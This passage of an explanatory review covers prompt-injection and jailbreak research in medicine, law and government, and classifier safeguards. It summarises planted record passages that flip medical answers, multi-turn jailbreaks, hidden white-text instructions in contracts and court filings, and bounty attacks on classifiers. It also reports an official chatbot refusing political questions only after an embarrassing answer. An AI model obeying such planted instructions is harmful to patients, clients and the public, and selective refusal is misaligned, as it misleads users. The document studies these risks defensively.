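Attacks in the user's message led to severe harm in 64% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. These figures are probably too high, because the team counted an answer as harmful whenever the judge model's verdict was unreadable, which happened 27% of the time. Four lightweight defences helped unevenly. At best, they reduced the severe-harm rate for attacks in the user's message to 50.7%, and one medical model refused twice as many harmless questions under the combined defence.

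In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tested whether a team of models is safer than a single model. Each team consisted of copies of one model that played different specialists and discussed a case. The researchers added a passage to each patient's record that argued for a wrong answer, and counted how many previously correct answers switched to it. With Llama-3.3-70B, this happened in 52% of cases for a single model and 61% for a team. With Qwen3.8-27B, the rates were 29% for a single model and 22% to 27% for teams. Teams help when some members disagree, but in these tests every member read the same planted passage.

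None of these studies covers a commercial flagship model released in 2026, so they don't show how much the newest systems have improved. Yang and colleagues found that newer models were not reliably safer than older ones, but the newest models they compared were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

### Users who intend harm to others

A jailbreak may harm someone who never used the model. In *Ethical Risks in Deploying Large Language Models*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested seven models between August and November 2025 on eight themes that violate Chinese medical ethics, including organ trafficking, inciting minors to suicide, medical bribery and concealing a positive HIV test. For each theme, they prepared three dialogues that combined role-play with a gradual build-up over several turns.

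Almost no direct request produced a harmful answer, but 138 of the 168 jailbreak attempts (82.1%) did. Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning gave harmful answers to 38% of the attempts, GPT-5 to 63%, and the other five models to between 96% and 100%. The published rates for individual models imply 143 harmful answers rather than 138, but this would raise the overall rate only to 85%.

The threshold for harm was low, since general information with a warning attached could count as a successful attack. Counting only answers with detailed, usable guidance still gives an attack success rate of 72.6%. Chinese norms also put foreign models at a disadvantage on some themes, such as commercial surrogacy, which is legal in some English-speaking countries.

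The models resisted the same technique better when the topic was bomb-making. This fits mismatched generalization, because safety training probably includes many more requests about bombs than about the blood trade. *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B* (2026) examines a similar weakness in a medical model, partly by asking it to endorse an unsafe order from a supposed doctor.

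Checks on medical accuracy do little against such users, because instructions for concealing an HIV test could be accurate. Huang and colleagues recommend verifying a user's claimed profession before giving sensitive information, but they did not test this, and it would not stop a corrupt professional. A refused user can also take the request to a weaker model, so one hospital's safeguards give outsiders only limited protection.

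### Leaked records

These attack studies measured harmful content. The evidence on leaks that Goh and colleagues cite comes mostly from general-purpose systems. In one experiment, malicious text on web pages caused an agent to reveal its earlier conversations with users. In another, an attack spread over several turns raised the average rate at which ten models revealed their system prompts from 17.7% to 86.2%.

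A leaked system prompt can help an attacker plan the next attempt, and the leak is itself a direct breach if the prompt contains passwords or patient data. Goh and colleagues recommend keeping passwords and patient data out of the prompt, separating the stored conversations of different users, and giving the model only the access its task requires. If the application gives a patient's assistant access only to that patient's record, no prompt can extract another patient's record from it.

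### Checks on drugs and evidence

The failures in the JAMA Network Open study suggest several checks that ordinary software could run on an answer before the patient sees it. One would look up each drug in official label data and compare its contraindications with the patient's conditions and other medicines. This would probably have stopped three of the 12 scenarios: thalidomide in pregnancy, methotrexate in pregnancy, and meperidine with the antidepressant. The check would need a reliable record of the pregnancy or the antidepressant, kept where the attacker could not alter it.

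A list of contraindications might not rule out a bad recommendation such as oxycodone for a headache, and ginseng may not have a drug label at all. Label data would also not catch a missed tumour or a vaccine that the model failed to recommend, because the answer contains no dangerous drug to look up.

Limiting what the assistant may recommend would cover more of the scenarios. A rule against recommending any prescription drug, similar to PatientGPT's rule against prescribing, would have blocked seven of the 12 if software outside the model had enforced it. To block the other five, which involved ginseng, the hospital would also have had to restrict the assistant to an approved list of non-prescription products.

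Lee and colleagues argue that the main defence should be to stop the injection, because the resulting recommendations look too much like normal advice for a later filter to catch. This argument is convincing for ginseng but less so for thalidomide, which a filter could recognise by name. None of the attack studies here tested label checks or a limited list of recommendations against an attacker, so the estimates for the 12 scenarios are only theoretical.

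Five of the scenarios relied on invented evidence. Lee and colleagues conclude that models cannot reliably tell a well-formatted fake abstract from a real one, so the check should use a trusted database outside the conversation. It would need to confirm that a cited study exists and supports the recommendation. A search by title could expose an invented meta-analysis but not a false description of a real one, and it would not help when the planted text cites no source. These studies did not test this safeguard either.

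The closest tested substitute is Sakib and colleagues' method, which compares claims with the patient's own findings. A small model first labels each sentence in the record as a finding, such as a test result, or a judgement, such as a diagnosis or recommendation. A larger model then checks whether any judgement supports the system's decision. If so, it assesses every judgement using only the findings and its own medical knowledge. The method deletes the judgements that fail, and the system decides again.

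The method works because models are better at assessing planted text than at ignoring it. When the team showed a model the passage it had just followed and asked whether the findings supported it, the model rejected the passage in 84% to 89% of cases. Across the systems tested on MedQA, the full defence lowered attack success rates from 22–61% to 4–7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean records. Existing defences did worst on notes containing claims of expert consensus, because they mostly screen for instructions and these notes contain none.

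An adaptive attacker who rewrote the passage up to five times, after seeing each answer, still succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases. The defence also deletes some true information. On the hardest questions, a correct note from a colleague raised accuracy from 37% to 83% without the defence but only to 52% with it, because the checking model could not confirm information it lacked. The defence does not check the findings themselves, so it would miss a falsified lab result. These tests used exam questions, which are much shorter and tidier than hospital records.

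### Clinician approval

Clusmann and colleagues recommend that clinicians check critical decisions, and Goh and colleagues would require a clinician's approval before an assistant changes a medication list or makes a referral. Requiring approval is a sensible limit on automatic action, but whether the clinician catches an attack depends on what they can see.

Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, planted instructions in hospital discharge letters that made Gemma-3-27B replace the diagnoses in its summary with general reassurance. In one version of the attack, an automated judge that saw only the summaries flagged 2 of 50. Two physicians, who apparently also worked without the letters, reviewed a sample of the same kinds of answer and flagged almost none of those with missing diagnoses. A clinician who compared the summary with the letter would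 presumably notice that a kidney cancer diagnosis was missing, but one who read only the summary would probably approve it.

The physicians did much better when hidden text in an image made the model recommend a particular drug. They flagged 87% of the answers under one version of the attack and 74% under the other. Physician approval therefore seems better at catching a suspicious recommendation than a missing diagnosis. For summaries, the approval screen should show the source beside the summary, with the main diagnoses taken directly from the record.

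Hauke and colleagues also tested a monitor in which a second model translates the first model's activations into plain language, and the automated judge reads this description instead of the answer. In the version where the judge had caught 2 of 50 altered summaries, it now caught 49. It raised false alarms on at most 2 of 50 clean letters.

The monitor caught only 7 of 50 cases of a subtler attack, in which planted text made the model recommend the blood-pressure drug nifedipine without revealing why. The attack succeeded in all 50. A hospital that uses a closed model through a provider's cloud service would also need the provider to run the monitor, because the hospital can't access the model's activations.

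### Incident reports

Some attacks will succeed, and an incident report that contains only the bad answer may not show why. In the simulated browser attack, the patient saw the original question while the model received an altered one. Investigators would need both versions to find the cause. For other failures, they would need the retrieved documents, the system prompt, the exact model version and a record of any fine-tuning. Goh and colleagues warn that a model corrupted before a hospital bought it can cause incidents that show no obvious trace of the tampering.

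Hospitals would also have to share reports, because one misleading answer looks like an ordinary error until the same document or model causes another elsewhere. They would have to share them carefully, since the evidence may include patient records and a working attack. None of the attack studies tested whether incident reporting reduces later harm.

### What medical-device rules require

Lee and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that the rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and European regulators focused on algorithmic bias and normal operating conditions. They said that neither set of rules required robustness to attack or red-teaming, and they called on regulators to require adversarial testing. If they are right, a hospital cannot take a device's approval as evidence that anyone tested it against attacks.

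The paper makes this claim only briefly in its discussion and cites no specific regulation, so it is a weak guide to current rules. The claim also seems too broad for Europe. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, included a duty to protect high-risk systems against manipulated inputs and poisoned training data, though that duty was to take effect later. A hospital buying an assistant should therefore ask the vendor which rules apply to the product and request the results of any attack tests.

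Assistants change after approval, so it would be useful to require vendors to repeat the attack tests whenever the model, its prompt or its document sources change substantially.

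## Failures in law and public policy and the safeguards they call for

The medical attacks described so far were experiments, but in law, courts have already punished people for attempting real attacks. Legal work creates a motive for these attacks because lawyers spend much of their time reading documents written by the other side, and a firm that runs those documents through a language model lets its opponent insert instructions to the model.

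### One contract's path through a review tool

Suppose a software supplier sends a customer's law firm a draft contract that caps the supplier's liability at a trivial sum. The supplier hopes the customer will sign without noticing the cap, so it includes an instruction for any AI reviewer to leave liability out of its summary.

The firm's tool first extracts plain text from the file. Melo & Alcântara's *Prompt Injection em Documentos Judiciais* (2026), a paper by a Brazilian law firm, points out that extraction mixes the visible text with text that no reader can see, such as white letters on a white background. The model cannot tell the two apart. The tool may then run each part of the contract through a detector, a classifier trained to spot prompt injections. If the detector misses the passage and the model follows it, the lawyer receives a fluent summary that omits the cap.

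Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested the detector stage. All three work at Ivo, which sells contract review software. They ran 11 freely available detectors on 683 commercial contracts and 510 public ones. They then inserted nine kinds of instruction aimed at an AI reviewer into 60 contracts from each set. Some used the blunt language of familiar attacks, while others were written as ordinary contract prose or disguised as leftover drafting notes.

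Four detectors flagged between 61% and 92% of the untouched commercial contracts, and two of them flagged every public contract. A small detector from Meta flagged no untouched contracts but did no better than chance at telling an attacked contract from its clean original. Horizon Labs trained the best detector on instructions hidden in documents. With its threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of contracts, it caught 31.5% of attacks in the public set and 38% in the commercial set. A list of five text patterns caught two of the nine kinds of attack and almost never raised a false alarm.

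The detectors responded mostly to familiar attack phrases and only slightly to the action being requested. Seven of the 11 gave a sentence a lower score when it named an AI system as its reader, although such wording is a fairly good sign of an attack. Attacks were also harder to detect in long documents. One detector flagged three of the four blunt attacks when they were tested alone, but only 2% of the contracts that contained them.

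Large language models did much better. Claude Opus 4.8 always scored the attacked contract as more suspicious than the clean original. A cheaper arrangement, in which the smaller Haiku 4.5 screened every contract and Opus checked the ones Haiku flagged, caught 90% of attacks at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus throughout. Opus raised no false alarms, but it was probably tested on a small sample. The paper describes its false-alarm rates as covering every contract, yet Haiku's rates of 1.67% and 5% match one and three contracts out of 60, and neither rate gives a whole number of contracts out of 683 or 510. If Opus was also tested on only 60 clean contracts from each set, its true false-alarm rate on either could be almost 5%.

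Some passages contained no instruction and only claimed that lawyers for both sides had already settled the point. The detectors were nearly useless against these, while the language models caught some. Such a claim can be true, so a lawyer has to ask the colleague who supposedly settled the point.

Heimann and colleagues measured whether software detected the attacks. They did not test whether the attacks caused errors in any review, and they left out text hidden by formatting. The medical experiments make it plausible that a review model would follow instructions in such a passage, but they do not show how often this would happen with contracts.

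There is even less evidence on leaks of privileged material, the confidential exchanges between lawyer and client. The contract study did not test for them, and the court cases below do not involve them. To leak such material, the tool would need access to the client's files while it read the supplier's draft, and a way to pass material out, such as comments that the firm sends back to the supplier. Having the tool read the other side's documents in a separate session with no access to client files would remove the first condition.

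### Hidden text in court filings

Brazil's labour courts use Galileu, a generative AI tool that helps judges and staff draft rulings. Marques reports in *Prompt injection* that a judge in Parauapebas fined two lawyers after Galileu found a hidden command in their petition. OAB-MT, the bar association of Mato Grosso state, puts the joint fine at about R$84,250, or 10% of the value of the claim. The command was to write a superficial defence that left the documents unchallenged, so its target was more likely the opposing lawyer's software than the judge's.

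Other cases followed. In July 2026 a labour court in Bahia sanctioned a lawyer after Galileu detected another hidden prompt, according to the OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026). Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026) reported that the bar in Rondônia suspended a lawyer under investigation before receiving the court's formal notice.

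Bush and Gray (2026) report in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that what appears to be the first US sanction for hiding a prompt injection in a court filing came on 6 August 2026, in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*. A plaintiff without a lawyer had put tiny white text into a motion in the Connecticut Superior Court. According to the decision, quoted in Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*, the text told any AI model to agree with the filing and work towards reversing the clerk's refusal to enter a default against the defendant. Judge Walter Spader noticed odd white space while reading the docket on paper.

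404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that the attack could not have worked on the court because it does not use AI to process documents. The judge punished the attempt under an existing rule that anyone who signs a filing certifies its good faith. He revoked the plaintiff's right to file electronically, according to Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight*, which advises litigators to check filings and disclosed documents for invisible text.

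These cases show that people try it, but not how often they try or how often it works, because courts can only punish the attempts that somebody notices. Deterrence is also uneven. A fine or suspension threatens a lawyer's livelihood, whereas the Connecticut plaintiff hid more messages in later filings, most of them jokes.

Judicial bodies have begun to respond. Brazil's National Council of Justice no longer treats the risk as hypothetical, and its technical note lists places where instructions can be hidden, including attachments, comments and file metadata (CNJ, 2026). The judicial intelligence centre in Minas Gerais classes hidden prompts as a new form of bad-faith litigation (CIJMG, *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé*, 2026). The state court of Acre adopted that note together with a security protocol for legal uses of AI (Cardozo and Silva, *Nota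 Técnica 24/2026*, 2026).

In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) defines "white text" as text that people cannot see but computers can read. The passage quoted in Doughty Street Chambers' *Updated Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* responds by stressing judges' personal responsibility for whatever goes out in their name. Holding judges responsible is reasonable, but it does not help them find the text. Melo & Alcântara observe that judges and opposing lawyers normally have neither the tools nor any obligation to inspect a PDF beyond what appears on the page.

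Researchers have attacked models used as judges, but those models were grading text, not deciding cases, so the figures here are not estimates for courts. Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, report success rates of up to 73.8%. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that attacks through the system prompt succeeded more often than attacks placed in the submitted text, by 15 percentage points on average. A litigant could normally use only the second kind, because they control only the text they submit.

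### What lawyers already have to verify

Invented citations differ from jailbreaks because nobody attacks the model. The model makes up a case, and the lawyer fails to look it up. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited nonexistent decisions. Lawyers already had a duty to check their citations, and professional bodies have since explained how it applies to AI.

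The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies existing ethics rules to generative AI. Lawyers must understand a tool's limits, protect client confidences when using it, and verify its output as thoroughly as the tool and task require. English guidance also makes lawyers responsible for verifying AI output. Because people without lawyers often lack the skills to do this, judges may ask them whether they used AI and what they checked, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (2025).

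In Opinion 512's example of contract review, a lawyer who has read a smaller set of contracts and found a tool's summaries of them accurate need not necessarily read the whole collection. This makes sense for honest errors, which a sample will tend to reveal. It is much weaker against an opponent, since accurate summaries of 50 ordinary contracts are very little evidence that the tool will correctly summarise one that a supplier has doctored. Looking up citations has a similar limit, because it exposes cases that don't exist but not clauses missing from a summary.

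A firm therefore also needs checks for hostile documents. It should keep the original file unaltered, because a printout or a cleaned copy does not preserve the evidence. 404 Media could confirm the Connecticut injections because the court's website still had the files as the plaintiff had submitted them.

Software can also turn each page into an image, read the visible text from it, and compare that text with the text extracted from the file. A lawyer would review any large differences. The comparison has to allow for small ones, because in a sample of the commercial contracts that Heimann and colleagues used, 90% contained words broken up by stray spaces.

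Neither step helps against an instruction in plain view, like most of those in the contract study. Requiring the tool to cite the clause behind each answer helps with false statements, but one of the tested attacks told the AI reviewer to cite a particular clause as its only source. A citation shows where an answer came from, but not whether the tool ignored other clauses. For the few points that could ruin a deal, such as liability, an ordinary keyword search would find every mention, including any the model left out, and a lawyer could then read those clauses in full.

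Heimann and colleagues recommend that a detector alert a lawyer instead of blocking the contract review. Even alerts could do harm with the detectors they tested, because up to 97% of the variation in scores came from differences between contracts rather than the presence of an attack, and lawyers who receive too many pointless alerts stop reading them.

### Chatbots that explain rules and benefits

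A person who jailbreaks an official chatbot mostly gains a screenshot of a bad answer. A prankster or political opponent can use it to embarrass the department, and other users may trust the chatbot less, but nobody else receives that answer. Somebody who changed a page the chatbot reads could do more damage, because the false answer would reach people who asked in good faith about their benefits or taxes. That attacker would first need a way to publish on a government website.

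Britain's GOV.UK Chat, which runs on Anthropic's models, limits this opening by answering only from guidance published on GOV.UK. The Government Digital Service, which develops it, acknowledged in *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) that jailbreaks had worked in internal testing and remained possible. Its *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the safeguards used since then. A router sorts questions by type, one guardrail blocks inappropriate questions before the model writes anything, and another checks the finished answer. Red teams that included the UK's AI Security Institute helped develop these safeguards.

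The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) contains the fullest public figures. More than 10,000 people asked roughly 26,500 questions in two pilots. The service counted 508 jailbreak attempts, about one for every 50 questions, and reported that its guardrails stopped them all.

If those 508 attempts were independent and typical, having no successes would put the success rate per attempt below 0.6%, with 95% confidence. But the service did not explain how it identified attempts or successes, and a jailbreak that got past both guardrails might not have been counted. Most pilot users were also presumably not skilled attackers refining their prompts over many turns, so the figure is weak evidence about determined attempts, though it is good evidence that casual ones usually fail.

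Checking answers only once they are finished makes users wait longer to read them. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, and users liked a version that displayed the text as the model wrote it. The service would have to redesign some of its guardrails to offer this, presumably because they only work on complete answers.

The failures that drew attention when the chatbot launched in May 2026 involved no attack. LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* reported that the tax expert Dan Neidle had asked whether a £1,000 rise on a £99,000 salary would affect his tax-free childcare. The chatbot told him that the scheme had no upper income limit, missing the well-known £100,000 cut-off. In the pilots, 90% of answers had met the service's accuracy standard, and many of the rest were incomplete.

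Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* notes that each point in an answer links to the official source and that the chatbot urges users to check it. These links help people who already doubt the answer, but a parent who reads that there is no income limit has little reason to click.

New York City's MyCity chatbot also failed without an attacker. When reporters asked it ordinary questions, it said that businesses could take a cut of their employees' tips and refuse cash, both of which were illegal, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city added disclaimers, improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the bot answered, then removed it by February 2026.

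Auditors had already found that identical questions could get different answers. The city's technology office claimed accuracy above 95%, but the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* put the August 2025 rate between 84.8% and 92.7% when it counted every question asked. The auditors recommended red-teaming. The office replied that it already did this and sent a one-page summary of a 2023 test.

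Restricting what a chatbot will answer has its own risks. The office reviewed 48 questions that MyCity should have answered and found that the chatbot had left 23 unanswered. People who get no answer may turn to general chatbots, which the Open Data Institute found do not reliably put official information first unless configured to.

People misled by an official answer also need a way to challenge the consequences. According to Which?, GOV.UK Chat saves a user's conversations for 90 days and keeps logs for 12 months, but a dispute over a tax return can last longer than either. A department could let users download each answer with its date and sources, and accept that record as evidence that they acted in good faith. It could also name an official who can correct the answer.

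### Political pressure on an official chatbot

An official chatbot also faces pressure from the government that runs it. The White House launched America.gov on 29 September 2026. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that the chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, draws on about 29,000 government websites and links to its sources. When reporters asked about the 2020 election, the chatbot contradicted President Trump by replying that official sources showed no fraud widespread enough to change the outcome.

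Within hours it began to refuse political questions. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reported that by the next day the chatbot would not discuss past elections, although it still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under his predecessor was the worst ever. The cause is unclear, but officials may have ordered the change, or engineers may have tightened a general filter on political topics. Nothing in either account suggests that an outsider attacked the chatbot.

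A ban on political commentary can be neutral, but whether an election had widespread fraud is partly a factual question with an official answer. A chatbot that refuses such questions only when the answer would embarrass the government is biased in the government's favour. Testers could detect this bias by asking matched questions about claims from different parties and comparing both the refusals and the answers. They would need to repeat these tests after each change to the chatbot and include persistent users who try to talk it into a partisan statement. Publishing the rules on political topics, with a dated record of changes, would help outsiders tell whether a refusal reflects a general policy or a reaction to one awkward answer.

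### Summaries of consultation responses

When a government consults the public on a proposal, a company or campaign group has a reason to manipulate the summary of responses. It could make support look larger or hide an objection, harming the people who raised it. This motive predates language models, and New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the roughly 22 million comments sent to a US regulator in 2017 about net neutrality were fake.

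The British government's Consult tool shows where a planted instruction might take effect. DSIT's *Consult*, the tool's official record, published in May 2025 while it was still in development, describes a chain of prompts to GPT-4o. The model first labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It then lists the themes in each batch of responses, merges the lists, and assigns each response to themes on the merged list.

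The batches are probably the weakest point, because a hostile response shares a prompt with other people's responses and an instruction in it could affect how the model describes theirs. A common objection would probably survive, because other batches would produce it too. One raised by few people might be left out of the merged list, and the last step cannot count a theme that isn't on that list. The tool checks that outputs have the right structure, but a list can pass that check with a theme missing.

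Consult's official record reports no attack on it, and the evaluation did not include one. Two policy advisers and the model each labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior adviser supplied the reference answers. The model matched her themes 62% of the time and the two advisers 70% to 73%, while the advisers matched each other only 62% of the time. With that much ordinary disagreement, a small manipulation could easily pass for a difference of judgement. The record discusses bias, opacity and specialist vocabulary as risks, but not responses written to deceive the model.

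DSIT relies on officials to review and edit the themes. That protects against a planted instruction only if they also read some original responses, which they should choose at random and read before seeing the model's themes. Suppose the model drops an objection that 2% of 5,000 respondents raised. A random sample of 200 responses has about a 98% chance of including the objection at least once, but only a 4% chance of including a lone hostile response. To find the source, officials could shuffle the batches, run the analysis again and look for themes that appear or disappear. They also need a separate check for duplicates, since large numbers of near-identical submissions can distort the totals without manipulating the model.

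Consult has no appeals process of its own because, according to the record, the tool makes no decisions, and each department handles complaints about its own consultations. But a minister can still base a decision on a summary that omits someone's objection. If the department published the themes before the decision and showed respondents which ones it had assigned to their responses, the respondents, who are best placed to notice an omission, would have time to complain.

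### Tools that draft policy analysis

An official who asks a model for a briefing on a policy such as sugar taxes may get an answer built from web pages, think-tank reports and submitted evidence. A food company or a foreign government could plant text in any of these sources to make the model drop an option or repeat a false cost estimate. This could harm the people who live under the resulting policy, who would probably never see the briefing.

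There is much less evidence about this use than about medical uses. GOV.UK Chat, MyCity and Consult do different tasks, so their results don't measure the risk here. The JAMA Network Open experiment, in which models accepted invented meta-analyses, makes the attack plausible but doesn't show how often it would succeed against a policy tool used by a trained analyst.

The safeguards can still be based on how the attack would work. Web pages change, so the tool should save a copy of every document it retrieves and link each factual claim to a passage in that copy. An analyst should open the source for any figure the recommendation depends on and check who published and funded it. For contested proposals, the department could have the tool make the case for each main option from the same documents. If the tool finds hardly any evidence for one option, an analyst who knows the field can judge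 whether the evidence is really that weak or whether something in the documents has steered the model away from it. The department could publish the evidence behind its recommendation before the decision, so that outside experts and the people affected can challenge sources the analyst trusted.

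## How classifiers screen conversations

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop a jailbroken model from answering requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It described the first version in January 2025 and one that uses much less compute in January 2026, and reported the results of attacks on both. Anthropic did not design either version to catch a wrong dose or a misleading contract summary.

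### From written rules to live blocking

The "constitution" is a set of rules in ordinary language that lists permitted and restricted content. The example for chemical weapons in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) permits listing common medications and explaining school chemistry, and restricts help with acquiring or purifying controlled chemicals. The permitted list keeps the classifier from treating all chemistry as suspect.

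A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse then writes questions for every category on both lists, and answers them. Another model removes any refusals. Software makes more examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and inserting them into known kinds of jailbreak, and another model writes new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The team adds harmless conversations collected from contractors and trains the classifiers on the whole set. To change what the classifiers block, developers edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain. Anthropic did this for Claude Fable 5 in August 2026 and cut biology-related blocks by about 85%, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

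The 2025 system had two classifiers. The input classifier scored the user's message. The output classifier scored the answer at every token, estimating from the text so far whether the complete answer would be harmful. If that score passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer. Users could therefore read an answer as the model wrote it.

### The first results

Sharma and colleagues began with a prototype and invited 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes. They estimate that 183 actively took part, spending about 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The top reward was $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten weapons-related questions. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai,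 so Anthropic could not have sold it.

One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed completely, but the team traced it to a fault in the surrounding software, which kept delivering up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. A deployer that adds a classifier needs to test that a flag stops the text in its own application.

The team then trained an improved version on a chemical-weapons constitution. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and it added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. Anthropic reports that the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded in an automated test fell from 86% to 4.4%. Some of those attacks targeted classifiers, but the testers had chosen them all in advance, so none adapted to the new version.

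A smaller comparison measured what each layer added, using a sample of prompts from the bounty programme. The attack success rate was about 14% against the safety-trained model alone, 2% with an input classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers. Even a model with no safety training gave a qualifying answer to only about 16% of the prompts, probably because many participants had reworded the questions so heavily that they no longer asked for the harmful information.

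### Judging the answer together with the question

Further testing exposed a weakness in using two separate classifiers, because each saw only the question or only the answer. Attackers could break up a harmful request, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had seen the question.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It scores the prompt, then the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes, each time with the whole conversation as context. This context helps in a medical chat, where "Two now and two more in an hour" could be sound advice or an overdose, depending on which tablets the patient asked about.

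Bounty hunters attacking this and the later systems had eight target questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The bounty hunters found 13 such attacks on the older design and two on the exchange classifier, though they made about three times as many attempts on the older one. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the finders' own estimates. One of the two attacks on the exchange classifier also got answers to all eight, after 100 hours.

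The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair because a larger model now had to process every answer.

### A cheap first stage

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running the larger classifier on all of them wastes computation. Cunningham and colleagues next put a smaller classifier in front of it. The smaller classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10%, to the larger one, which decides whether to refuse. The first stage can flag harmless exchanges without annoying users, since a false alarm only triggers a second check. But the larger classifier doesn't check any attack that the smaller one misses.

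The small classifier costs about a third as much as the large one. If the large one costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost of the two stages is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units,

and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. The cheap classifier had become the main expense. To save much more, Anthropic needed a first stage that cost almost nothing.

### Reading the model's activations

A linear probe provides one because it reuses the activations that the model has already computed while writing. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

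zₜ = Wᵀψₜ + b

p(harmful | x₁, …, xₜ) = σ(zₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

Here x₁, …, xₜ is the conversation up to token t, ψₜ is the list of activations at that token from every layer, W holds the weights and b is a constant. The raw score zₜ is called a logit. A logit of 0 means a 50% estimated probability of harm, 2 means 88% and −2 means 12%. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, the sum takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

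A probe that could stop an answer on the strength of one token would raise many false alarms, because single tokens sometimes get freakishly high scores. During training, the team therefore averaged the logits over a window of M tokens, and 16 worked about best:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 8, the average is −1.4, and the answer continues. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so it stores only one number between tokens.

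The training labels create a further difficulty, because each applies to a whole conversation. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one goes on to ask for a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by giving more weight to the positions where the probe is most confident of harm:

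loss = Σₜ wₜ · ℓ(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The penalty ℓ is −log σ(z̄ₜ) for a harmful conversation (y = 1) and −log(1 − σ(z̄ₜ)) for a harmless one (y = 0). The sums start at the first token with a full window behind it. A small τ concentrates the weight on the highest scores, while a large τ spreads it evenly. The team used τ = 1.

In a conversation with smoothed scores of −3, −3 and 2 at three positions, the third position gets 98.7% of the weight. If the conversation is harmful, the loss is only 0.17, compared with 2.1 under equal weights, so the probe is barely penalised for scoring the opening as harmless. If the conversation is harmless, the loss rises from 0.74 under equal weights to 2.1. This heavier penalty suits live screening, where one false alarm cuts off the rest of the answer.

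The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The attack success rate against it was about 1.4%, lower than against the smaller separate classifier and almost as low as against the larger one. The probe did worse when it used fewer layers, and it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Its errors overlapped less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' errors did with each other, which is a good reason to combine the probe with a separate classifier. Anthropic adds that an attacker will find it harder to manipulate a model's activations than its output. That is plausible, but the exchanges came from people attacking other defences, so they don't show how well the probe resists attacks aimed at it.

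### Combining the two scores

In the January 2026 system, the probe monitors every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose a pharmacist asks about the toxic dose of a heart drug. The probe gives a logit of 2, which is high enough to escalate. The classifier finds an ordinary clinical question and gives −3. The final score is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−3) = −0.25, or a 44% probability of harm. If the system refuses above 0, the answer goes through. (Zero is only for illustration, because Anthropic sets its thresholds according to how many refusals they cause.)

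Suppose a disguised request for a weapon also scores 2 on the probe, but only −1 on the classifier because the disguise partly works. The final score is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65, so the system refuses a request that the classifier alone would have allowed.

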